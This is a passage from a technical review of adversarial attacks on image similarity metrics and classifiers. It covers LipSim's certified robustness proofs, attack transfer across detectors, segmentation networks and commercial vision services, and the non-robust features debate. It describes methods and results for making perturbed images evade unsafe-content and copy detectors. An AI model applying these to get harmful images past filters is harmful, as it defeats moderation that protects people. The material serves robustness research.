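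LipSim has 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers of a type called SDP-based Lipschitz layers. Each layer subtracts a correction from its input and scales the correction so that the result can't change too fast. The simplest case has a single input number $x$, a weight $w$ and an offset $b$:

$$\phi(x)=x-\frac{2}{w}\max(0,\,wx+b).$$

The correction is zero where $wx+b$ is negative, so the function's slope is 1. The correction has a slope of 2 where $wx+b$ is positive, so the function's slope is $1-2=-1$. The output therefore never changes by more than the input does, whatever value $w$ takes in training. The full layer applies the same principle with matrices.

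The encoders in DreamSim aren't 1-Lipschitz, so Ghazanfari and colleagues couldn't reuse them directly. Instead they used distillation, training LipSim's network to give embeddings similar to DreamSim's for ImageNet pictures, without using the class labels. They also gave the network copies with altered brightness, contrast and colour, and trained it to match the embeddings of the unaltered pictures, so that it would rely less on colour.

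Finally, they tuned the network on NIGHTS with the same kind of hinge loss as DreamSim, but with margins of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 instead of 0.05. A larger margin forces the two distances further apart, so an attacker has to move the reference's embedding further to reverse their order.

Cosine distance rescales embeddings to length 1, which can magnify small changes when the embeddings are short. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, but after rescaling they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. LipSim avoids this by adding a fixed vector to every embedding to lengthen it, then shortening any embedding longer than 1 to exactly 1. Shortening in this way never moves two points further apart. If an embedding is still shorter than 1 after the addition, LipSim gives no answer. This didn't happen for any image in NIGHTS.

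### Proof of the guarantee

Suppose $f$ is 1-Lipschitz and all the embeddings have length 1. The cosine distance between images $x$ and $y$ is then $1-\langle f(x),f(y)\rangle$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to $x$, the distance changes by

$$\begin{aligned}
|d(x+\delta,y)-d(x,y)| &= |\langle f(x+\delta)-f(x),\,f(y)\rangle|\\
&\le \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\,\|f(y)\|_2\\
&\le \|\delta\|_2.
\end{aligned}$$

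The second line uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last line uses the Lipschitz condition and the fact that $f(y)$ has length 1. So no perturbation can change the distance by more than its l-2 size.

When $y$ is the original image itself, there is a tighter limit. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance, so

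$$d(x,x+\delta)=\tfrac12\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2\le\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

A copy detector could use this limit. If it reports a match whenever the distance is at most 0.3, it can miss an altered copy only if the l-2 norm of the perturbation exceeds $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. If the perturbation makes the embedding too short, LipSim abstains, and the detector could send the picture to a person for review.

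For a budget of 1.0, the proven limit is 0.5, not much below the mean distance of 0.6 that the feature attack reached on DreamSim. But when Ghazanfari and colleagues ran the same attack on LipSim, the distances stayed close to zero, far below that limit.

### The certified radius

A similar argument gives a guarantee for the two-alternative test. Let $a$ be the candidate closer to the reference $x$, and $b$ the other one. The test is a linear classifier on the embedding of the reference, so the answer can't change while the perturbation is smaller than

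$$R=\frac{d(x,b)-d(x,a)}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2}.$$

The certified radius is the difference between the reference's distances to the two candidates, divided by the distance between the candidates' embeddings. Suppose the distances to $a$ and $b$ are 0.20 and 0.32, and the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ are 0.80 apart. The radius is then $(0.32-0.20)/0.80=0.15$. No perturbation of the reference with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.15 can change which candidate is closer, including one computed for a classifier.

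Ghazanfari and colleagues compare this with an earlier formula for Lipschitz classifiers in general. For LipSim, the older formula always divides the gap by 2, the largest possible distance between two embeddings of length 1. It would give a radius of only 0.06 in the example. The new formula is better because it uses the actual distance between the candidates.

Center smoothing, which Aounon Kumar and Tom Goldstein introduced in 2021, is another certification method. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes the center of a ball that contains at least half of the outputs. It works with ordinary networks but needs many evaluations per image, while LipSim's radius requires only the embeddings of the three pictures. Its proof also relies on the triangle inequality. Perceptual metrics often satisfy this only approximately, which makes the resulting bounds very loose.

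### How much the certificate covers

The certified score is the share of triplets that LipSim answers correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The table shows the results on NIGHTS for the networks distilled from DreamSim.

| Score | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.4 | Margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58% | 83.33% | 82.89% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 62.88% | 65.40% | 66.39% |
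| Certified at 72/255 | 35.36% | 43.69% | 44.90% |
| Certified at 108/255 | 11.18% | 21.11% | 23.46% |

Raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.69 percentage points but more than doubled the certified score at the largest radius. All three networks are 1-Lipschitz, so the improvement came from larger gaps between the two distances relative to how far apart the candidates are.

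The choice of teacher made little difference. With a margin of 0.5, a network distilled from OpenCLIP reached a certified score of 25.38% at the largest radius, compared with 23.46% for one distilled from DreamSim. The results therefore don't fully support Ghazanfari and colleagues' claim that distilling from DreamSim gave the best certified scores.

These radii are small compared with the changes most attacks make. An l-2 size of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps in a single colour value, or only about 0.09 steps in every value of a 224 by 224 image. Even 108/255 (0.42) is about the size of the error from rounding every colour value in such an image to the nearest whole step. Changing every value by one step gives an l-2 size of 1.52.

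The certificate would therefore cover only the smallest classifier attacks. DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet would have an l-2 size of about 0.37 on a 224 by 224 picture of medium brightness, so LipSim can rule out an effect only on the triplets with the largest radii. A typical PGD attack that changes every value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale has an l-2 size of about 12, nearly 30 times the largest radius in the table.

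LipSim probably withstands many perturbations outside its certified radii. In the team's own tests, the margin-0.2 network kept 82.89% accuracy under APGD at a budget of 0.5, while its certified score was only 11.18% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42. The certified score is a lower limit on robust accuracy because it counts only answers that no attack can change. The APGD result is an upper limit because a better attack might succeed more often. The proof is conservative because it assumes the perturbation moves the embedding by its full l-2 size in the worst direction, which may not be possible for a given image.

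The guarantee is weaker on BAPPS. The margin-0.5 network scored 74.29% without an attack and had certified scores of 31.20%, 15.07% and 6.77% at the three radii. Possible reasons are that the network was trained on NIGHTS rather than BAPPS, and that distorted versions of the same patch may leave smaller gaps between the distances.

### Later tests of LipSim

Croce and colleagues re-tested LipSim on NIGHTS with 100 steps of APGD:

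| Metric | No attack | l-infinity attack, 4/255 | l-2 attack, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| LipSim before tuning on NIGHTS | 86.6% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 88.5% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |

The l-2 score of 53.1% means that, on just over half of the triplets, the attack failed to make LipSim choose the wrong candidate. The score is close to chance, but it doesn't mean that LipSim was guessing. Both budgets are far larger than the certified radii, so a stronger attack could still lower these scores.

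Much of the resistance comes from tuning with a large margin. Before tuning on NIGHTS, the network already had 1-Lipschitz layers but scored only 26.5% under the l-2 attack.

LipSim scored lower in the re-test than in the original results. Ghazanfari and colleagues reported 61.84% at an l-2 budget of 3 for a LipSim network whose ordinary score matches that of their margin-0.2 version. Croce and colleagues got 46.6% for that version. The two teams' ordinary scores also differ by about three points, so they may have used different copies of the network or prepared the images differently. They may also have used different numbers of attack steps.

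LipSim's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. In the original paper, it scored 75.27% under plain PGD but only 15.19% under APGD, both at an l-infinity budget of 0.03. The certified scores don't vary with the attack because they are computed without running one.

Croce and colleagues also used the metrics to detect unsafe images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. Without an attack, the margin-0.5 version of LipSim recognised 65.8% of unsafe images, compared with 95.6% for DreamSim. When they altered the images by up to 8 steps per colour value so that the metrics would rate them as similar to safe ones, LipSim recognised 26.2% and DreamSim 5.4%. LipSim would therefore be the worse choice for a filter that rarely faces attacks.

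Croce and colleagues suggest that LipSim's simpler architecture may explain its lower accuracy on ordinary images. The Lipschitz condition alone probably doesn't explain it, because different photographs are usually far apart in pixel space. If two 224 by 224 images differ by a tenth of the brightness range at every colour value, their l-2 distance is about 39, while embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz network could in principle give such images very different embeddings. The robust CLIP models that Croce and colleagues trained use larger, pre-trained encoders and do better than LipSim with and without attacks, but they have no certificate.

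## Attacks carried to separately trained networks

An attacker often has a public classifier but no access to the similarity model they want to fool. The perturbation then has to use pixel patterns that both networks respond to, even though they share no weights. Most experiments on this kind of transfer have tested perturbations on object detectors, segmentation networks or other classifiers rather than on perceptual metrics, so they are indirect evidence about similarity models. They still show which conditions help a perturbation transfer.

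### Between segmentation and detection

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported an early test of attacks across tasks. A detector assigns a class to each of the many boxes it proposes in an image, and a segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel. The attack picks a random wrong class for every box or pixel. At each step, it lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of the wrong one, but only for boxes or pixels that the network still classifies correctly. It stops when none are left, or after 150 steps for detection and 200 for segmentation.

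The team tested each perturbation on the other task, with several kinds of network. The relative efficiencies below are calculated from the results using Pulfer and colleagues' formula. FCN is a segmentation network and Faster R-CNN is a detector. Each can use one of several classification networks as its encoder. ZFNet is closely related to AlexNet.

| Source | Target | No attack | Transferred attack | Direct attack | Relative efficiency |
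|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 68.9 | 56.3 | 7.2 | 20% |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | FCN, VGG | 54.9 | 43.1 | 4.1 | 23% |
| FCN, AlexNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 68.9 | 68.6 | 7.2 | 0.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | FCN, VGG | 54.9 | 51.9 | 4.1 | 6% |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | FCN, AlexNet | 35.7 | 31.7 | 4.0 | 13% |

Perturbations transferred better between networks of the same type than between networks with the same task. When both networks used VGG but had different tasks, the perturbation did about 20% of the damage of a direct attack. Between two detectors, one using ZFNet and the other VGG, it did about 5%.

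Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbations depend closely on the network's architecture. Another possible explanation is that the two VGG networks may have been fine-tuned from the same classifier, since detectors and segmentation networks usually start from weights trained to classify ImageNet. If so, the first two rows would be little evidence of how attacks carry over between unrelated networks.

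A later experiment fits the ancestry explanation. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, trained three segmentation networks with identical architectures but different initial weights. They altered street scenes so that one network's output formed a picture of Hello Kitty. That network labeled at least 96% of the pixels as intended, but the altered scenes rarely fooled the other two. Attacks did transfer between classifiers built on the same architecture, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the failure. Xiao and colleagues suggest that segmentation networks differ in how they use each pixel's surroundings.

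The test was demanding because the second network had to produce the same chosen picture, Hello Kitty. If it had mislabelled much of the street without producing that picture, the result would still have counted as a failure to transfer.

The perturbations in the 2017 experiment were also very small, changing each colour value by less than half a brightness step on average, although single values could change by much more. Like DeepFool, the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded on the first network, and attacks that stop there tend to transfer badly. A longer attack with a larger budget might have transferred much better.

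The damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size. The VGG detector scored 69.1 without an attack and 5.9 under the original perturbation, but 68.7 when the team shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns. The team also found that perturbations computed on different networks hardly interfere with one another, so an attacker can add them together. The sum of four lowered the score of a detector based on ResNet-101, which was not among the four sources, from 80.2 to 64.5. The best single perturbation lowered it only to 73.9. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a similarity model uses could try the same approach.

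### Attacks on middle layers

A classifier's last layer has one output per class, so an attack on the label pushes the image across boundaries specific to those classes. A detector may use different classes, and a similarity model has no classes at all. Earlier layers respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which nearly every vision task needs, so disturbing those features should affect more kinds of network.

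Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, built an attack on this idea. Lowering the contrast of a photograph makes objects hard to pick out, and their attack does something similar to the numbers inside a network:

1. Run the image through a public classifier and keep the output of one middle layer.
2. Compute the standard deviation of all the numbers in that output.
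3. Change the image in the direction that lowers the standard deviation.
4. Bring any colour value that has moved more than 16 steps from the original back to that limit.
5. Repeat 100 times.

The attack uses no labels and no head. To explain why it should harm many tasks, Lu and colleagues treat the rest of the network as linear. Let $a$ be the layer's output and $w_c$ the weights that turn it into a score $y_c$ for some feature or object. A small step that reduces the standard deviation changes the score by

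$$\Delta y_c \;\propto\; -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}.$$

A score is usually high because $a$ and $w_c$ have their large entries in the same positions, which makes the covariance positive. The step then lowers the score, whatever $y_c$ measures.

This argument explains missed objects better than it explains changed answers. Suppose a layer outputs (9, 1, 1, 1), where the first number is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". Moving every number halfway to the average of 3 gives (6, 2, 2, 2). The cat score has fallen by a third, so a detector that reports only scores above 7 would miss the cat. But the cat score is still higher than the dog score, and the two tie only when all four numbers are equal.

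The same holds for similarity. If these numbers were an embedding, the altered image would be at a cosine distance of 0.055 from its original, and its distance from a dog picture at (1, 9, 1, 1) would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.56. The altered image is less distinctive, but it is still closer to its original than to the dog picture. In a real network, the layers after the attacked one aren't linear, so flattening a middle layer can still change the label or the nearest neighbour.

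On VGG-16, attacks on the middle layers did more damage to detectors and segmentation networks than attacks on the first or last layers, and they also reduced the standard deviation the most. Lu and colleagues reason that the pixel budget limits how much the first layers can change, and that the values near the output are already fairly uniform.

They computed perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers and tested them on five detectors and three segmentation networks. The table shows results on the COCO photographs for attacks computed on VGG-16. None of the target networks in the table uses VGG. The tables in the paper's main text leave out the scores without an attack, so the first column of numbers gives the highest score under any attack, which came from a short PGD attack on Inception-v3. The unattacked scores are presumably at least that high.

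| Target | Weakest attack | PGD on VGG-16's label | Dispersion reduction on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (detection) | 46.8 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| RetinaNet (detection) | 23.9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| SSD (detection) | 25.2 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (detection) | 27.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Mask R-CNN (detection) | 27.5 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepLabv3 (segmentation) | 49.4 | 22.3 | 17.2 |

The middle-layer attack was stronger on every target in the table, but an ordinary attack on the classifier's label also caused most of the drop in score. Changing the source network and running PGD for longer lowered the Faster R-CNN score from 27.0 to 4.9, and switching to the middle layer lowered it by another 2.4 points. Across all the detection tests on COCO and PascalVOC, the average score was 12.8 under dispersion reduction and 16.7 under the best alternative.

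These perturbations transferred much better than those of Xie and colleagues, but the results are not comparable. A limit of 16 steps allows changes dozens of times larger than the 2017 averages, and the attack ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at the first success. Running the attacks for more steps didn't cause overfitting. They all continued to transfer well, unlike the iterative attack between classifiers that lost strength after one step.

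### Tasks with no classes in common

Lu and colleagues also tested four commercial services in Google Cloud Vision, whose networks they knew nothing about. Two of these share no classes with ImageNet: one estimates whether a picture contains adult content, and the other finds and reads text. The team used 100 images for each service and counted Google's answers on the unaltered images as correct, so every score without an attack is 100 by definition. MI-FGSM is the momentum version of the iterative classifier attack, and DIM also resizes and pads the image at random while computing the gradient.

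| Attack on VGG-16 | Image labels | Object detection | Adult content | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41% | 42.6 | 62% | 15.9% |
| DIM | 39% | 36.5 | 57% | 16.1% |
| Dispersion reduction | 23% | 32.9 | 35% | 4.1% |

An attack that aims only to change an ImageNet label made the adult-content filter miss 38% of the pictures it had previously caught. Having different classes from ImageNet's, or no classes at all, evidently doesn't fully protect a model.

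However, the experiment has no control with random noise. Even random changes of up to 16 steps can make small print hard to read, and the top label can change from "dog" to "puppy" without any serious error. The two classifier attacks also ran for only 20 iterations. Longer runs had made them considerably stronger against the public detectors, so part of dispersion reduction's advantage here may come from its longer run.

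Classes can also be mismatched when both networks are classifiers but were trained on different datasets. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* and included a noise control. Their attack is also relevant to the reverse question of whether attacking similarity changes the labels a classifier assigns.

### From similarity to labels

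Luo and colleagues attack the cosine similarity between embeddings instead of the label. For each image in a small batch, they find the other image that is least similar to it. They then alter the image to minimise

$$\max\left(0,\; s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{far}}\right),$$

where $s_{\text{own}}$ is the altered image's similarity to its own original and $s_{\text{far}}$ its similarity to the least similar image. (The full version also gives more weight to whichever similarity is further from its goal.) This amounts to a direct attack on a two-alternative test in which one candidate is the unaltered reference and the other a completely different picture. The attack has reached its goal once the altered image is no closer to its own original than to the other picture.

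A second term keeps the change hard to see by using a wavelet transform to penalise changes in the picture's coarse content. With the simple wavelet the team chose, the coarse content is the average of each 2 by 2 block of pixels. Raising two pixels by 3 steps and lowering the other two by 3 leaves the average unchanged, so the term does not penalise this change. This also suggests a weakness, since a service that shrinks a picture to half its size by averaging such blocks would remove such changes.

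When the attacked embedding came from the classifier's own encoder, the attack changed the label on 98.0% of ImageNet images and more than 99% of CIFAR images. As in the feature attacks on DINOv2, the attack affected the labels because the embedding and the classifier shared an encoder. However, that encoder was trained to classify images and was not a perceptual metric.

The transfer test used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as sources and ImageNet classifiers as targets, with a limit of 10 steps. The table shows the paper's success rate, which is how often the target's answer was wrong or changed. The GD-UAP attack adds one fixed pattern to every image.

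| Source | Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gaussian noise | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | GD-UAP | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Similarity attack | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | GD-UAP | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Similarity attack | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The similarity attack beat noise in every test, but only by 7 to 9 percentage points, and noise alone accounts for about half of its success rate. The source networks were trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, which may partly explain the weak effect. CIFAR and ImageNet also both contain animals and vehicles, so the networks were trained on similar subjects even though their lists of classes differed.

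The DSVA attack is better evidence for the reverse direction because it starts from encoders trained without labels, including DINO. It trains a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation for an image in one pass, to lower the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images. It uses DINO for overall structure and MAE for local texture. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with a limit of 16 steps, 90.3% of the altered images fooled the classifier VGG-16, 68.0% fooled ResNet-50 and 56.3% fooled a vision transformer.

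The size of the perturbation can't explain most of this. The fast gradient sign method, which changes nearly every colour value by the full 16 steps, fooled the same vision transformer on only 11.9% of images. Perturbations that disturb DINO's and MAE's features can therefore fool separately trained classifiers, though changes of this size may be visible.

In the benchmark, LTP, which trains its generator to change a classifier's feature maps, had an average success rate of 75.1% over 13 targets, compared with 58.5% for DSVA. But DSVA did slightly better on the vision transformer, with 56.3% to LTP's 53.5%.

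### How far attacks between classifiers now reach

Attacks now transfer between classifiers much better than they did in the early experiments. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, all the attacks below used ResNet-50 as the source and a limit of 16 steps. Swin is a second type of vision transformer.

| Attack | How it works | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Attacks the label | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
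| MI-FGSM | Attacks the label, with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| ILA | Pushes one middle layer further from its original output | 68.7% | 12.8% | 32.1% |
| BFA | Suppresses middle-layer features peculiar to the source | 94.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| OPS | Averages gradients over random changes to the image and the network | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Attacking a middle layer doesn't guarantee better transfer. ILA did better than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 but slightly worse on the vision transformer. BFA did much better on both, because it is designed to separate features that many networks use from those that only the source network uses.

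OPS got the best result with a different approach, fooling the vision transformer on 90.6% of images. The benchmark's default for attacks like OPS is to keep the ordinary loss on the class label. This suggests that an attack on the label can transfer well to other networks if the attacker prevents it from exploiting details of one network. A difference in architecture alone is therefore weak protection, and older experiments that used a plain iterative attack probably understate the danger to similarity models.

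The 90.6% figure can't be assumed to hold for DreamSim or CLIP, because every target in the table is an ImageNet classifier with the same classes as the source. As in the worked example, an attack can change a classifier's label without changing a similarity model's answer.

The success rates also include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. One target in the benchmark, an adversarially trained classifier, misclassified 39.7% of images under I-FGSM, 40.6% under MI-FGSM and 38.4% under a generator-based attack. Such different attacks are unlikely to have such similar effects, so most of these errors would probably occur without any attack.

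Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones under equal conditions. Some papers had compared an attack that transforms the image against only attacks that don't, which made it look better than it was. Success rates from the papers that introduced the attacks are therefore a poor basis for comparing them, even when the papers state the same budget.

### One pattern for every image

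A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. It needs no computation for each new image, so it would suit someone who wants to get thousands of pictures past a filter. GD-UAP is an attack of this type. In the test from CIFAR to ImageNet, its effect ranged from nearly none to about five percentage points above noise.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that a single universal perturbation on CLIP can transfer to other images, models, image domains and tasks at once. It calls this super transferability. Earlier universal attacks in its comparison target CLIP encoders specifically.

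An attack that succeeds on several tasks may not have fooled several unrelated encoders. Many systems that caption pictures or answer questions about them contain a copy of a CLIP encoder. If the attacker used the same encoder or a close relative as the source model, the test is closer to attacking one encoder in two uses than to attacking two separate networks.

A universal perturbation could also bring the embeddings of unrelated pictures closer together, an effect with no parallel in classification. Suppose two unrelated pictures have embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), at a cosine distance of 1, and the perturbation adds (0, 0, 2) to any embedding. The distance between the two altered pictures is then only 0.2, while each is 0.55 away from its own original. A copy detector that stores clean originals might miss the altered copies. If an attacker could also place altered pictures in the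 collection, the detector might match unrelated pictures to each other. Real encoders won't respond to a perturbation so uniformly, but the example shows why an experimenter should compare altered pictures with both clean originals and other altered pictures.

### Hand-designed features

All these experiments used features learned in training. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a neural network's adversarial examples also fool classifiers whose features are computed with a formula that people wrote. These features, called histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), record how strong the edges are in each of several directions within each small cell of a greyscale picture. A conventional classifier then uses these numbers to assign a class.

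The team fine-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, computed perturbations on it with a limit of 4 steps, and tested them on HOG classifiers. They also tested them on AlexNet, for comparison with transfer between neural networks. The table shows accuracy with the HOG settings that worked best. The nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the three stored images with the most similar features, and the kernel SVM learns a curved boundary between classes.

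| Target | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG, nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% |
| HOG, kernel SVM | 86.2% | 59.8% | 73.0% |
| HOG, small neural network | 64.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% |
| AlexNet | 90% | 77% | 83% |

Across all HOG settings and the four conventional classifiers, the fast gradient sign method removed 16.6% to 59.1% of the original accuracy at this budget, compared with 14.4% for AlexNet. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features provide no inherent defence.

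The nearest-neighbour result is the most relevant to similarity, because this classifier depends entirely on which stored images are closest. The team appears to have tested it on altered versions of the stored images, as in copy detection. With one of the other HOG settings, it correctly classified 54.3% of unaltered stored images but only 26.9% of images it had not stored. It correctly classified 30.4% of the images altered with the fast gradient sign method, so the perturbation removed most of the advantage of having the original in the collection.

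But the experiment doesn't establish that the neural network's gradients were responsible. It lacks a control with random noise or shuffled perturbations, and any fine-grained noise can create the edges that HOG measures. The fast gradient sign method did more damage than PGD in all 32 comparisons with conventional classifiers. Hsain and colleagues suspect that PGD overfits to VGG-16. A simpler possibility is that the fast gradient sign method makes larger perturbations, because it changes almost every colour value by the maximum allowed.

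The size of the perturbations is in doubt. With a limit of 8 steps, the paper reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.83 between the pixels of the original and altered images. A change that small can lower the cosine that far only in an almost black image. Either the team computed the cosine on something other than ordinary colour values, or the perturbations exceeded the stated limit.

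## Whether different tasks share the features that attacks exploit

A perturbation made for one network can also fool another that shares none of its weights, so something outside the networks must give them similar weaknesses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace these weaknesses to the training data. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with particular classes. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that improves its accuracy. Networks trained on the same pictures learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools them all. Whether it also fools a similarity model depends on whether that model learned the same patterns.

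### Robust and non-robust features

In this account, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or -1, and that each feature averages zero over the dataset. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]>0.$$

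It is robust if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps identify the right class in unaltered images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one. Suppose furriness averages 0.8 in the direction of the right class and a faint texture averages 0.5. If an attacker can shift furriness by 0.2 and the texture by 0.9, their averages become 0.6 and -0.4, so only the texture now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use both features because both are useful on unaltered images. Adversarial training computes the loss on perturbed images, where relying on the texture increases the loss.

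Both definitions include the label $y$, so a feature is useful or robust only for a particular task. For a similarity model, $y$ might be the candidate that people chose in a two-alternative test. A texture that helps tell cats from trucks may not help predict that choice.

### The relabelling experiment

To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which mainly the faint patterns matched the labels:

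1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.
2. Take a training image, such as a picture of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "frog".
3. Alter the image slightly with PGD so that the classifier labels it "frog".
4. Store the altered image with the label "frog", although people still see a dog.
5. Repeat this for every training image, then train a new classifier on the results in the ordinary way.
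6. Test the new classifier on unaltered images with their true labels.

They used CIFAR10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". They limited the l-2 size of each perturbation to 0.5 on CIFAR10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which is about two brightness steps per colour value on both datasets. In one version they chose the target class at random, and in the other they used the next class in a fixed list, so the target for every dog was "frog".

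| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with the fixed list is the stronger evidence, because everything a person can see in its images points to the wrong label. A network that had learned from those images what dogs look like would label the dogs in the test set "frogs". The new classifier gave such shifted answers for only 16.2% of the CIFAR10 test images and the true class for 43.7%, whereas guessing would get 10% right. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of frogs.

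A control experiment supports this reading. The team computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained classifier, whose answers rarely change when images are altered this slightly. The new classifier then assigned 5.8% of the images to their true class and 65.5% to the shifted class, because it had learned from what the pictures showed.

The version with random target classes is harder to interpret because the same control scored 25.2%, well above chance. Perturbations can add a little of the target class's visible appearance. Gabriel Goh measured this effect in a 2019 comment and found that a classifier could gain a small amount of accuracy from it.

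Ilyas and colleagues also trained five other architectures on the relabelled images made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. This fits the idea of shared features, but it is a correlation across five architectures, all of them classifiers learning the same classes.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

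Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network instead of regularities in the data. As evidence, he constructed perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks, and found that a classifier couldn't learn to recognise ordinary images from them.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and consider them consistent with their account of transfer, since a new classifier learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer. It is still unclear how much of an ordinary attack's effect comes from shared patterns and how much from quirks. PGD changes the image in whatever direction raises the loss fastest, so a typical perturbation probably contains both. The relabelling experiment shows that the shared part is large enough to train a classifier, but not that most of the perturbation is shared.

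### Encoders trained without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that if non-robust features are real regularities in images, they should also be useful in other kinds of training. This objection matters more for similarity models.

They tested this with another construction from the 2019 paper. To make each training image, they took a labelled picture, such as one of a cat, and an unrelated picture, such as one of a ship. They changed the ship picture until an ordinary classifier's last hidden layer produced nearly the same activations for it as for the cat, then labelled the result "cat". The image still looks mostly like a ship, so the label fits only its non-robust features. With an adversarially trained classifier, the same procedure produces an image that looks like a cat and contains mainly robust features.

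The team trained encoders on these images using class labels, contrastive learning, MAE and diffusion. Contrastive learning gives two edited versions of the same picture similar embeddings and different pictures dissimilar ones, while a diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. The team then trained a linear head on each encoder with the same images and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. The table shows this as a share of the accuracy that the same kind of training achieves on natural images.

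| Dataset and training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, contrastive | 79% | 43% |
| CIFAR10, worst of the four methods | 79% | 31% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, class labels | 88% | 65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 78% | 7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 86% | 14% |

Li and colleagues found that non-robust features taken from a classifier were far less useful to encoders trained without labels. Non-robust features taken from the self-supervised encoders didn't carry over well either. They call non-robust features shortcuts that belong to one way of training.

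The test is hard for label-free training, though, because the "cat" image still shows a ship, and training an encoder without labels does little to make it represent a faint pattern instead of the ship. In a natural photograph, the pattern and the visible cat occur together, so an encoder might learn both. The CIFAR10 scores of 31% and 43% are also well above the roughly 11% that guessing would give on this scale.

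Li and colleagues then tested transfer on CIFAR10, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps. In one experiment, they attacked an encoder through either its classification loss or its contrastive loss and measured both. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. This seems to conflict with the experiments on pedestrians and birds, in which attacks on classifiers made retrieval substantially worse.

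The contrastive loss may miss damage that matters for retrieval. It compares two edited versions of one picture. If both versions contain the perturbation, their embeddings can both move from, say, (1, 0) to (0, 1). The loss stays low because the embeddings are still identical, but a copy detector that stores the original would measure a cosine distance of 1 between it and either perturbed version. The team also measured the supervised encoder's contrastive loss through an extra head, which could hide some changes in the embedding.

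In the other experiment, they attacked classification heads on separately trained encoders. Perturbations transferred well among three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between encoders trained in different ways, even when both were ResNets. An ImageNet classifier's adversarial examples should therefore affect LPIPS, which contains such a classifier, more than they affect DINO.

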